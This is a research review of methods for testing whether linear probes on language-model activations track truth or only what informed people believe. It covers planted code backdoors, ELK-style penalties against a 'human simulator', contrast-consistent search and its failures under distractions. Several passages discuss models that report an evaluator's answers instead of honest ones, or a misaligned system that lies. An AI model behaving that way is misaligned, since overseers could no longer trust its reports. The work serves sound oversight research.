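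Planted secrets avoid part of this problem. A security team could hide backdoors in some of a large set of new programs, and skilled reviewers could then examine them all with their usual tools. Researchers would keep only the programs the reviewers passed, some of which would have backdoors. The reviewers believe all of these are clean, so a probe for their beliefs should have an AUROC of about 0.5, though it could do somewhat better if they were less confident about the programs with backdoors. A truth probe should score well above that if the model can detect the backdoors. The model can't have read an expert's opinion of these programs, because nobody has written about them.

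Planted backdoors may have a recognisable style, so a probe could score well by detecting recent edits. Having the same team make harmless edits to the clean programs would reduce that risk. This design, too, is a proposal, and it would still provide little evidence about backdoors that the team could not have thought of.

### Freezing verdicts until events settle them

Researchers could also record the probes' verdicts on questions that nobody can answer yet, then score them once the answers are known. By then, the testers will know more than anyone did when the model was trained. No probe study of this kind appears to exist. The nearest example is *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), whose forecasts were generated in February 2024 and checked in October 2024. Its probabilities came from the model's output tokens rather than its activations.

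The test would need a record of what informed people expected on the same date, because only events on which the probes disagree can distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for human belief. The number of events required depends on how much the model knows. If the truth probe is right in 60% of the disagreements, the test needs about 80 disagreements to reach a significance level of about 0.05. If the probes disagree about one event in ten, the test must follow about 800 events.

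Forecasting may also be the wrong task, because a truth feature can't track an event that the model has no way to predict. A poor score might then reflect the choice of events rather than the probe. *FOReCAst* (2025) found that models did not clearly do better on events closer to the end of their training data, and concluded that forecasting requires more than access to knowledge. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that accuracy varied greatly with the topic and wording of the question.

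A better test would use facts that already exist but are not yet public, such as the result of a completed drug trial that nobody has analysed. The model may have picked up relevant signs from the chemistry, as in the thirty-year drug example. Many trials report within months, so this would be faster than waiting for long-term harm to appear.

Outcomes can also leak to the model before the test. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) checks the written reasoning behind confident, correct predictions for signs of a leak, such as describing a future event in the past tense. A probe gives only a number, so it can't be checked this way. Researchers would need to freeze both the model and the probe before anyone who might write about the result learned it.

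### Computer-checked proofs

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. If it accepts a proof of a previously open conjecture, researchers get a verdict that doesn't depend on whether experts find the argument convincing. They still have to trust the program and check that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. They could then use the verdict to score a probe on a model whose training ended before anyone had a proof. This is also a proposal rather than an established method of testing probes.

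Only surprises would help to separate truth from human belief. If mathematicians expected a conjecture to be true and someone proves it, both probes may well have been right. A more useful case is Euler's conjecture of 1769, which implied that no four positive fifth powers add up to another fifth power. In 1966 a computer search found a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can check the sum, whatever they thought of the conjecture beforehand. If experts are right about nine in ten of the conjectures that get settled, 50 settled conjectures would include only about five surprises. A truth probe would have to get all five right and make no mistakes on the others to match the evidence from five out of five in the earlier sign test.

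Researchers could get more surprising results by generating thousands of minor mathematical statements, asking specialists for quick predictions and then settling the statements with a proof assistant. But this would distinguish truth only from specialists' offhand opinions, not from what people would conclude after using every available method, including the proof assistant.

Mathematical statements are also an awkward test for a linear probe. A model usually can't settle an open conjecture while reading it, so a probe could fail because the model had not done the mathematics. Giving the model time to work on the problem would help, but researchers would then have to check whether the probe was just detecting the model's written conclusion.

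Passing would show only that a probe works on mathematics. Checking a program for a backdoor is closer to mathematics than judging a drug's long-term safety, because programmers can sometimes prove that a small program never performs a forbidden action. Such proofs could provide trusted verdicts on programs that reviewers had misjudged, but nothing similar exists for drugs.

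## Choosing by simplicity, scope and other theoretical virtues

When observations cannot separate two theories, scientists often look to other merits, which philosophers call theoretical virtues. W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian listed five in *The Web of Belief*: conservatism (upsetting as few existing beliefs as possible), modesty (claiming no more than necessary), simplicity, generality and refutability. Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He considered these values that influence a choice rather than rules that determine it, because scientists disagree about what counts as simple and how much simplicity matters.

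Someone with a truth probe and a human-belief probe could choose between them the same way. But a virtue helps only if probes with it are more likely to be right about statements people can't check.

### Do the virtues point to truth?

Scientific realists, who hold that our best theories are roughly true, usually treat the virtues as signs of truth. Samuel Schindler, for example, argues that a theory with all five standard virtues is likely to be true. Van Fraassen argues instead that the virtues give us reasons to use a theory, whether or not we think it is true.

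Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that even if realists won this dispute, many ties between theories would remain. Serious rivals all have some virtues, usually to different degrees, and nobody has a principled scale for weighing one virtue against another. For example, geologists argued for decades in the twentieth century about whether continents move. Continental drift fitted the magnetic record in ancient rocks, but several established geological theories fitted better with fixed continents. Both sides could appeal to coherence with other knowledge, so they also had to argue about which knowledge mattered more.

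Tulodziecki's own position, the "epistemic labour view", is that a virtue has epistemic value when it helps achieve one of the goals of science, which include more than truth. A virtue might, for instance, help scientists make progress on an open problem without making the theory more likely to be true. This approach is useful for probes because the goal, correct verdicts on hard statements, is unusually clear. We can ask what each virtue contributes to that goal.

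### What learning theory justifies

In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg examines what machine learning's mathematical argument for simplicity supports. Suppose an algorithm picks the model in a class H that makes the fewest errors on random labelled examples. If H is small or otherwise limited, that model will probably do almost as well on new examples as the best model in H.

The calculation is easiest when H is a finite list of |H| models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's accuracy on n random examples is within ε of its true accuracy, provided that:

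n ≥ ln(2|H| / δ) / (2ε²)

Guaranteeing accuracy within five points at 95% confidence takes about 880 labels with two candidates and about 2,120 with 1,024. A simpler class therefore needs fewer labels for the same guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that simplicity in this setting is a condition for a guarantee about accuracy rather than an independent virtue of the kind Kuhn had in mind.

The guarantee depends on the class, so it doesn't favour one probe in that class over another. The truth probe and the human-belief probe are both linear classifiers of the same activations, so they share whatever guarantee that class provides. The argument also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so labels from C, the set of checkable statements, support a guarantee only about C.

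The guarantee is also relative to the class H, and the best model in H may still be poor. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) concludes that prior knowledge has to limit the preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, extends the argument to regularization, which trades some fit to the data for simplicity. Related results are still disputed. Daniel Herrmann argued that one could just as well build efficient algorithms that favour the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that such algorithms are impossible once the definitions are complete, but they defend simplicity as a practical basis for algorithms and not as a route to truth.

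Choosing still requires some preference beyond fit. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about systems trained on an evaluator's feedback. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training procedure is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's judgments. The theorem does not rule out a procedure that favors some optimal systems over others, perhaps by examining their internals. A theoretical virtue could supply that preference, but the theorem does not indicate which virtue would supply the right one.

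### Simplicity

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for simplicity in a 2022 reply to Burns's proposal. He argued that if a model represents truth linearly, reading off the truth is much simpler than calculating answers that merely look true. He thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be the simpler rule, at least for some time after models pass human level. He was less confident about things that a model understands and people don't, because he saw no clear reason for a model to represent ordinary-language claims about them simply.

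Some evidence supports that worry. In 14 small models, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compared a single truth axis with a full linear probe. The larger the share of facts a model could not produce, the further the axis fell behind the probe. The simplest readout may therefore be least adequate when a model can produce the fewest facts.

#### Penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues had already tried to use simplicity as a training rule in their vault example. They added penalties meant to make training favor the direct translator, which reports what the predictor's internal state implies, over the human simulator, which outputs what a person would conclude. The table also includes penalties on abrupt changes, the number of activations and large updates, which entrants suggested in the Alignment Research Center's contest.

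| What the penalty discourages | Why it should count against the human simulator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, translating into human concepts may be more complex still |
| Computation time | The simulator has to run that model for every question | The training questions may need little human reasoning |
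| Use of late stages of the predictor's computation | The simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the thief will take the diamond |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so changes elsewhere don't affect it | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and output nonsense with any other |
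| Abrupt changes of answer | A thief who is slightly faster than the camera changes what people see, but hardly changes the events | If the predictor stores sentences, adding "not" is a small change to its state and a large change in meaning |
| Dependence on many activations | The simulator needs enough of them to reconstruct the video | Sometimes fewer activations settle what people will believe than what is true |
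| Large updates to the reporter as the predictor improves | Keeping a translator up to date should be easier than replacing it with a simulator | The predictor may develop a new way of predicting, for which adding a simulator is easier |

Christiano and colleagues thought penalising computation time was more promising than penalising complexity, because a translator can reuse much of the reasoning about the world that the predictor has already done. They couldn't rule out that, on a cleverly chosen set of training questions, this reuse would reduce computation enough for the penalty to favour the translator.

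These counterexamples show only that each penalty could fail in the worst case. Most of the penalties have a more basic problem with linear probes, which do no reasoning. If the network has already computed both truth and informed belief, a linear probe does the same amount of work to read either one. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, each list of activations has 4,096 entries, so a probe without a constant has 4,096 parameters and takes 4,096 multiplications to run, whichever feature it tracks.

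The penalty on abrupt changes doesn't separate them as intended either. If the activations change by Δφ, a linear probe's score before the logistic function changes by at most:

|θ| · |Δφ|

where |θ| is the length of the list of weights. Penalising abrupt changes thus comes down to penalising large weights. As with the earlier blend of truth and human belief, that favours whichever feature is stronger in the activations. "Simplicity" in this sense is just salience under another name.

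#### Measures of probe complexity

John Hewitt and Percy Liang also proposed control tasks, which have arbitrary labels, to find out whether a probe reads a property from the activations or learns the task by itself. For truth probes, one could toss a coin for each city, give every statement about that city the resulting label, and test a probe on new statements about the same cities. A probe that does well has enough capacity to memorise cities. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and high selectivity is evidence that the real property is easy to read from the activations.

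Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the receiver trains a probe on the labels sent so far, and the next label y costs:

−log₂ p(y) bits

where p(y) is the probability the probe gave it. With a useless probe, 1,600 balanced labels cost 1,600 bits. With a probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, they cost about 118. The total is low if a probe learns the task accurately from few examples, so this measure rewards ease of learning as well as the final score.

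Both measures depend only on the activations and the labels, so on statements in C they give truth and informed belief identical values.

Such controls can still identify worse rivals. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B after replacing its weights with random ones. AUROC on held-out statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model, so the probes were not creating the distinction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether a classifier using only a statement's wording can match a published truth probe. On a transfer from statements about cities to negated statements about Spanish translations, the wording-only classifier had an accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for probes on two sizes of Llama 2. On a transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than", the wording-only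 classifier scored 0.00, the smaller model's probe 0.07 and the larger model's probe 0.55. The smaller model's probe therefore got nearly every label backwards, as the wording-only classifier did.

#### The cost of computing the feature

A measure must depend on how the network computes truth and informed belief to give them different values. One rough measure is the earliest layer at which a feature is readable. Mallen and colleagues' rule, which picks an early layer, helped separate correct answers from a model's upcoming output, since a model usually has to compute the answer before it can misreport it.

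But early availability can also favour the wrong feature. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4, but on negated statements those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they were tracking the core claim and ignoring the "not". Choosing the earliest layer with a near-perfect score would therefore have selected this cruder feature. At layer 7, the core-claim direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more.

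A model could compute truth and informed belief in either order. It might detect the backdoor first and then infer that reviewers would miss it. Or it might first infer from the program's ordinary appearance that reviewers would pass it, and find the backdoor only after more computation. For statements that are hard for people, the second order seems at least as likely, because evidence that people find hard to use may also take a model longer to use. Researchers could change one feature and check whether the other changes in later layers. This would show which feature depends on the other, but not which one represents truth, because a model could derive belief from truth or start from common belief and correct it.

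Simplicity is thus a good reason to use a linear probe and to be suspicious of an elaborate one, but not to prefer one linear probe over another, at least until someone shows that models need less computation to work out what is true than to work out what an informed person would believe.

### Scope

A theory has wide scope if it covers many kinds of phenomena. By analogy, a probe has wide scope if it works on topics and sentence forms absent from its training data. Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements also work on negated ones. The probes worked on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", with better results for "and" on several topics. But the bar for success was low, since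 any AUROC above 0.5 counted.

Other results show limits to how widely a probe applies. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on statements that two cities are both in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about how many of five cities are in a given country. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the model did represent the information, but along a different direction. A probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached 0.96 on facts about cities, yet probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, so much that the old and new directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for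 medical statements still worked when the style of language changed, but that negation and a change of source material were real problems.

An earlier study by Junteng Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on one task failed on others, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalized better.

Wide scope within C does not help distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what informed people believe. It can help rule out narrower alternatives, since a probe that has only learned facts about cities should fail on chemistry, and one that ignores "not" should fail on negations. But informed people have beliefs about cities, chemistry and arithmetic. They reject the negation of what they accept, and if they accept two statements they will usually accept both joined by "and". As long as the new statements lie in C, a successful transfer is equally likely for either probe, and so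 is a failed one. If the network hasn't computed how many of the cities are in Germany, it may have represented neither the truth of the claim nor what an informed person would conclude.

Ying and colleagues found a further reason why scope doesn't single out one direction. They trained a probe on all their types of truth together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and all of them classified statements well across every type. Some or all of these could be duplicate encodings of truth, and one could be informed belief, but we can't tell which from their wide scope.

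When Ying and colleagues shifted activations along directions specific to one type of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Shifting them along a general direction made performance slightly worse, so the most general direction did not have the most useful effect on the model's answers.

Anyone who needs a probe for many kinds of statement should still demand wide scope, because failures on new kinds reveal probes that depend on a particular topic or phrasing. Wide scope doesn't help distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks informed belief unless the new statements include some with trusted answers that informed people would get wrong.

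### Coherence with other knowledge

A hypothesis about a probe should fit what people know about how models develop. Judging that fit would require a theory of training that predicts which features a model forms and how prominent they become. No detailed theory of this kind exists, but a simple calculation shows what it would need to provide.

Suppose that truth and informed belief differ on a share d of statements. When they differ, a share q of texts follows the facts and the rest follow belief. Each text gives a yes-or-no verdict, and the model has no other clue to it. Let h(x) be the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability x. A model that already represents belief then gains this much per statement by also representing truth:

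h(d·q) − d·h(q)

A model that already represents truth gains this much by also representing belief:

h(d·(1 − q)) − d·h(q)

With invented values of d = 1% and q = 5%, adding truth saves about 0.003 bits and adding belief saves about 0.075, or 22 times as much. The two save the same amount at q = 50%, and truth saves more above that. The value of q probably varies a lot by subject. It should be high for text that records what a program printed and low for essays about whether a drug is safe. This calculation ignores how much computation each feature takes, and a model may represent a feature for reasons other than its direct use in prediction.

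On this reasoning, training on ordinary human text is more likely to make belief prominent in a model than truth, except where the text records events directly. The view that models infer what sort of author or character produced a text has similar implications. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on this view and cites work by Joshi and colleagues suggesting that models group truthful personas separately from untruthful ones, which would help explain why truth-related behaviour carries over between topics. But a persona that is truthful on checkable matters could be an honest, well-informed person who would sincerely make false statements about the backdoor.

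Later stages of training can change how well truth probes work. Ying and colleagues fitted probes to ordinary truths in Llama models and tested them on answers that a model had changed to agree with a user. The AUROC was 0.74 for both the 70B and 8B models trained only to predict text, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively for the chat versions, which had further training. A theory that covered only text prediction would therefore leave out something that affects probes. Rewards from human raters could make raters' impressions more prominent in a model, and rewards for programs that pass automatic tests could do the same for facts about code.

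Of these virtues, only coherence could justify changing the odds between a truth probe and a human-belief probe, because it draws on evidence about the network that the labels don't contain. That evidence is currently weak. For models trained mainly on human text, it gives some reason to suspect that the most prominent truth-like feature represents human belief, though a truth feature may also exist.

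### The remaining virtues

The other virtues on Quine's and Kuhn's lists are easier to judge.

| Virtue | Which probe it favours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Neither, since both are right throughout C | Use it to remove weaker candidates |
| Consistency between a probe's own verdicts | Probably neither, since informed beliefs are mostly consistent too | Require it of both |
| Conservatism | The human-belief probe, because its verdicts upset fewer existing beliefs | Don't use it to judge verdicts on hard statements |
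| Modesty | The human-belief probe, because its success doesn't require the model to know more than people | Let it lower the prior odds of truth, but no more than that |
| Refutability | Neither, since later discoveries could count against both | Require dated, definite verdicts from both |
| Fruitfulness | The truth probe, if people can follow up its surprising verdicts | Use it to decide what to investigate |

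Conservatism is the most misleading of these virtues. Someone who trusts the probe whose verdicts on the backdoor and the drug sound more sensible is selecting for agreement with informed people. Sterkenburg reports a similar complaint about science from the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued that demanding consistency with accepted theories can protect the oversights in those theories.

Fruitfulness is the virtue closest to what Tulodziecki has in mind. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the programs that pass review contains a backdoor that a longer search would find. A probe flags 100 programs that reviewers had passed, and the reviewers search them again and find five backdoors. That is 50 times the expected rate, and a probe that tracked the reviewers' original beliefs would have had no basis for flagging those programs. Before the search, the probe's surprising flags were only a reason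 to look. The discoveries are evidence for the probe, although they cover only backdoors that people can recognise once they know where to search.

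## Using properties that can be checked without labels

Laudan and Leplin argued that empirically equivalent theories may not stay equivalent. They also argued that even if two theories have exactly the same observable consequences, evidence may support one more than the other, because a theory can gain support from evidence it doesn't predict.

*Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022) sets out the example of continental drift. If every region of the Earth once lay at a different latitude and longitude, its climate should have changed, and its old iron-bearing rocks should be magnetised in a different direction from its young ones. Measurements of the rocks support the theory of drift and, through it, the claim that climates changed, although that claim alone implies nothing about magnetism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one of two empirically equivalent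 theories can therefore be better supported if it follows from a more general theory that has succeeded elsewhere and its rival does not.

Evidence that supports a claim doesn't always support what the claim implies. Learning that a playing card is red doubles the chance that it is the ace of hearts, but the chance that it is an ace stays at 1 in 13.

A correct prediction can also provide no evidence for a theory. Suppose someone claims that reading scripture causes puberty, makes 1,000 boys read it from the age of seven, and finds nine years later that all of them have reached puberty. The theory predicted this result, but the boys would have reached puberty anyway.

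For a probe, the more general theory would be an account of how language models represent truth. It might imply that a truth feature gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, or that it is confident wherever the model has good information. Anyone can check those properties without knowing the right answers. If E is the result of such a check, then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | probe tracks truth) / P(E | probe tracks human belief)

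If both kinds of probe would certainly pass, the ratio is 1 and a pass is no more informative than the boys' puberty.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known label-free method is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced. It takes a yes-no question and writes it out with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model's activations for the two versions differ because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final word, the method subtracts the average activations for all "Yes" versions from those for each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions.

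A linear probe then assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the "Yes" and "No" versions. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the average, over all questions, of this loss:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so the confidence term on the right penalises uncertain outputs. The confidence term isn't enough by itself either, because a probe that always outputs 0 would satisfy it. After training, the probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and an average above 0.5 counts as "yes".

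Here is the loss for some invented candidates on the question "Does this program contain a hidden backdoor?"

| Candidate | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth feature | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Human-belief feature | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Always undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The loss is higher for the last two candidates than for the truth feature and the human-belief feature, which have the same loss. Reviewers who believe the program is clean also reject the claim that it has a backdoor, so their beliefs are as consistent as the facts.

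The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose the reading that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They note that joining statements with "and" could in principle identify the "true" end without labels. A joined statement is true only if both parts are, so joined statements should fall more often at the "false" end. This method works equally well if the probe has found a feature that represents what humans believe.

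The method does find something useful. On ten datasets, its accuracy averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages cover five models and exclude a sixth that had been trained on most of the datasets. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They caution that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models' answers, so the drop may have been caused by the unusual prompt rather than by the false answers in it.

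Consistency may have contributed little to this success. A simpler method takes the difference between each pair's activations and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component). It doesn't require probabilities to add up to 1, yet its average accuracy was 70.1%.

### Arbitrary features with a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss permits any set of answers whatever. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 for each question q, assigned in any way at all, and define a probe by:

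p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of yes-no answers, and for each set there is a probe with zero loss.

A second theorem covers probes that output intermediate probabilities. For any such probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on the questions where the answers differ produces such a probe. The swap flips those answers but leaves the loss unchanged because both terms of the loss are symmetric in p⁺ and p⁻.

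These theorems establish that such probes exist, but they don't show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. The probe that training finds depends on other factors, such as the prompt, the optimiser and the model. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to prompts and trained each type of probe with 50 random seeds. The results below are for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

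In the simplest experiment, the model had to judge whether film reviews were positive. Farquhar and colleagues ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Probes based on the first principal component mostly detected which of the two words ended the prompt, rather than the sentiment of the review. So did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some with 100% accuracy.

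They then replaced the random word with an opinion. In the prompt, they described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly gave her opinion of the review as positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than a representation of her belief.

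A subtler version avoids that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while still doing well on other topics, and the rest gave the right answer. Probes based on the first principal component mostly gave correct answers.

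Unlike an ordinary linear probe fitted to labels, contrast-consistent search can reach very different solutions from different random seeds, so the seed test for underspecification works on it without labels. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss. This method can't reliably distinguish a probe for the correct answers from one for Alice's answers if both have equally low loss.

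Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without adding a distraction. On questions that invite common misconceptions, an instruction to interpret each question literally improved accuracy for one model, but the differences were less systematic for the others. They also found that contrast-consistent search agreed with the principal-component method more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would, which they take as further evidence that the consistency requirement has little effect. But we should expect some extra agreement, because both methods will tend to get the easy questions right.

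A few labels would be enough to reject the Banana probe and the probe that tracks Alice's explicit opinion, because both are wrong on about half of the reviews. The experiments are more worrying for statements without labels, where a probe could track a prominent distraction without anyone noticing. Farquhar and colleagues expect extra consistency requirements to exclude random words but not the beliefs of simulated people, since those beliefs are usually consistent too.

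### Burns's confidence test

Burns proposed a further check for cases where a truth feature and a human-belief feature both pass the earlier ones. A model well past human level has knowledge that people lack. On questions that require this knowledge, the human-belief feature should stay near 50%, because people would answer "I don't know", while the truth feature should be far from 50%. Researchers would therefore pick the candidate that is more confident on these questions.

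The examples below are invented. The correct answer is "true" in each row, and the commentator feature tracks what an opinionated commentator would claim.

| Statement | Truth feature | Human-belief feature | Commentator feature | Test selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This newly discovered enzyme still works at 60°C. | 0.90 | 0.52 | not a candidate | Truth |
| This program of two million lines contains a hidden backdoor. | 0.90 | 0.04 | not a candidate | Human belief |
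| This newly discovered enzyme still works at 60°C. | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.02 | Commentator |

The test succeeds in the top row because nobody has heated the enzyme and biochemists would give roughly even odds. The model was trained on thousands of related protein sequences, which provide good evidence for its answer.

The test fails on the backdoor because reviewers have searched the program and are confident that it is clean, so the human-belief feature, at 0.04, is further from 0.5 than the truth feature. When a reader raised this kind of case, Burns replied that testers can choose statements on which people have no real opinion. That is a good answer for choosing a feature, but a probe chosen using statements about enzymes must then judge statements about backdoors. A probe could pass the test by tracking the model's own estimate where people have no opinion and human belief where they do.

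In the bottom row, the commentator feature is wrong but gets selected because its output is the most extreme. Scaling up a probe's weights can also inflate its confidence. Researchers could first rescale every candidate so that its confidence matches its accuracy on checkable statements. This would remove differences that come only from scaling, but a commentator could still be accurate on checkable statements and overconfident about everything else.

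Burns discussed a related rival to the truth feature, one that represents what a misaligned AI system would claim and could be just as confident. He suggested that a system has to keep track of when it is lying, so it should be easier to predict when the two features disagree from a lying system's representations than from an honest system's. No similar test would identify a human-belief feature, because people who sincerely believe that the program is clean are not lying.

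The test also assumes that a human-belief feature will show uncertainty on questions where a careful person would be undecided, which nobody has established. People without an opinion often write nothing, and those who do write tend to sound sure, so a feature that helps predict human text may indicate confidence even on these questions.

This limits how much the test can prove. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assumption is right, in which case a truth probe would certainly be confident on all the chosen statements and a human-belief probe certainly would not. If it is wrong, suppose each kind of probe has a 60% chance of being confident throughout. Seeing a confident probe then multiplies the odds in favour of truth by:

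(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.7

That support raises the probability from 50% to about 73%. More statements of the same kind won't raise it further, because they don't show whether the assumption is right. That would take separate evidence about how models represent human uncertainty.

### Harder conditions for label-free methods

Canavan and colleagues tested whether label-free methods still work when something other than truth is prominent. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for most experiments and the 70-billion-parameter version for others. The methods included:

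- *Prompting.* The model labels statements directly, or uses its own earlier labels as examples and tries again over several rounds.
- *Unsupervised probes.* These use contrast-consistent search or the first principal component.
- *Easy-to-hard probes.* Researchers train a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then apply it to a harder task.
- *Combined training.* A probe minimises the contrast-consistent loss on the hard task and ordinary loss on the easy labels together.
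- *Ensembles.* A weighted vote combines up to 256 random directions or principal components. The weights depend either on agreement with the rest of the ensemble or on performance on the easy task.

In the first set of experiments, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. One version of the prompt included a statement that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense usually changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement is the most salient of the three features.

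Another dataset consisted of political claims with fact-checkers' accuracy ratings and labels for left or right leaning, which were uncorrelated with accuracy. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's verdicts matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. With a prompt about factual correctness, every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched leaning better. A user could therefore ask which claims were correct and get consistent verdicts that mostly reflected political leaning, with no sign that they did.

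The result was similar for news comments. The task was to identify sexually explicit comments, but all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods except repeated prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched sexual explicitness.

Truth and political leaning can compete in this way because the methods rely mostly on how prominent a feature is. The easy labels don't help much, since they are for statements about larger and smaller numbers, which have no political leaning and so can't be used to penalise a probe for tracking it.

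Some training sets were badly unbalanced, as they would be in a search for rare backdoors. If every statement in the set is true, all the "Yes" versions are true and all the "No" versions are false. Subtracting each group's average should then remove much of the information about truth along with the information about the final word. Probes trained only on correct mathematics solutions did worse than those trained on a balanced set, as expected, but probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

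The task closest to finding backdoors was distinguishing safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. That probe, which never used the unbalanced set, reached 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller one.

The last experiment bears directly on the confidence test. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no objectively correct label. They wanted a probe to be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. If G is the set of scores for mathematics and P the set for politics, their measure of relative confidence is:

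½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²]

This measure approaches 100% if all the political scores lie at the mathematics average, and equals 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. If the two averages were equal, 60% would mean that the political scores were about 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores. The averages weren't always equal, and contrast-consistent search partly separated the examples by dataset, so its low score doesn't come from overconfidence alone.

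Two refinements also failed to solve the problem of salient features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters before subtracting averages, so that the subtraction removes a prominent distraction along with the final word. Canavan and colleagues found that this did not appreciably improve accuracy when the professor's opinion was present. The second refinement, giving every member of an ensemble scores with the same spread, made accuracy worse. The ensembles and combined methods sometimes did better than the other methods, but not reliably.

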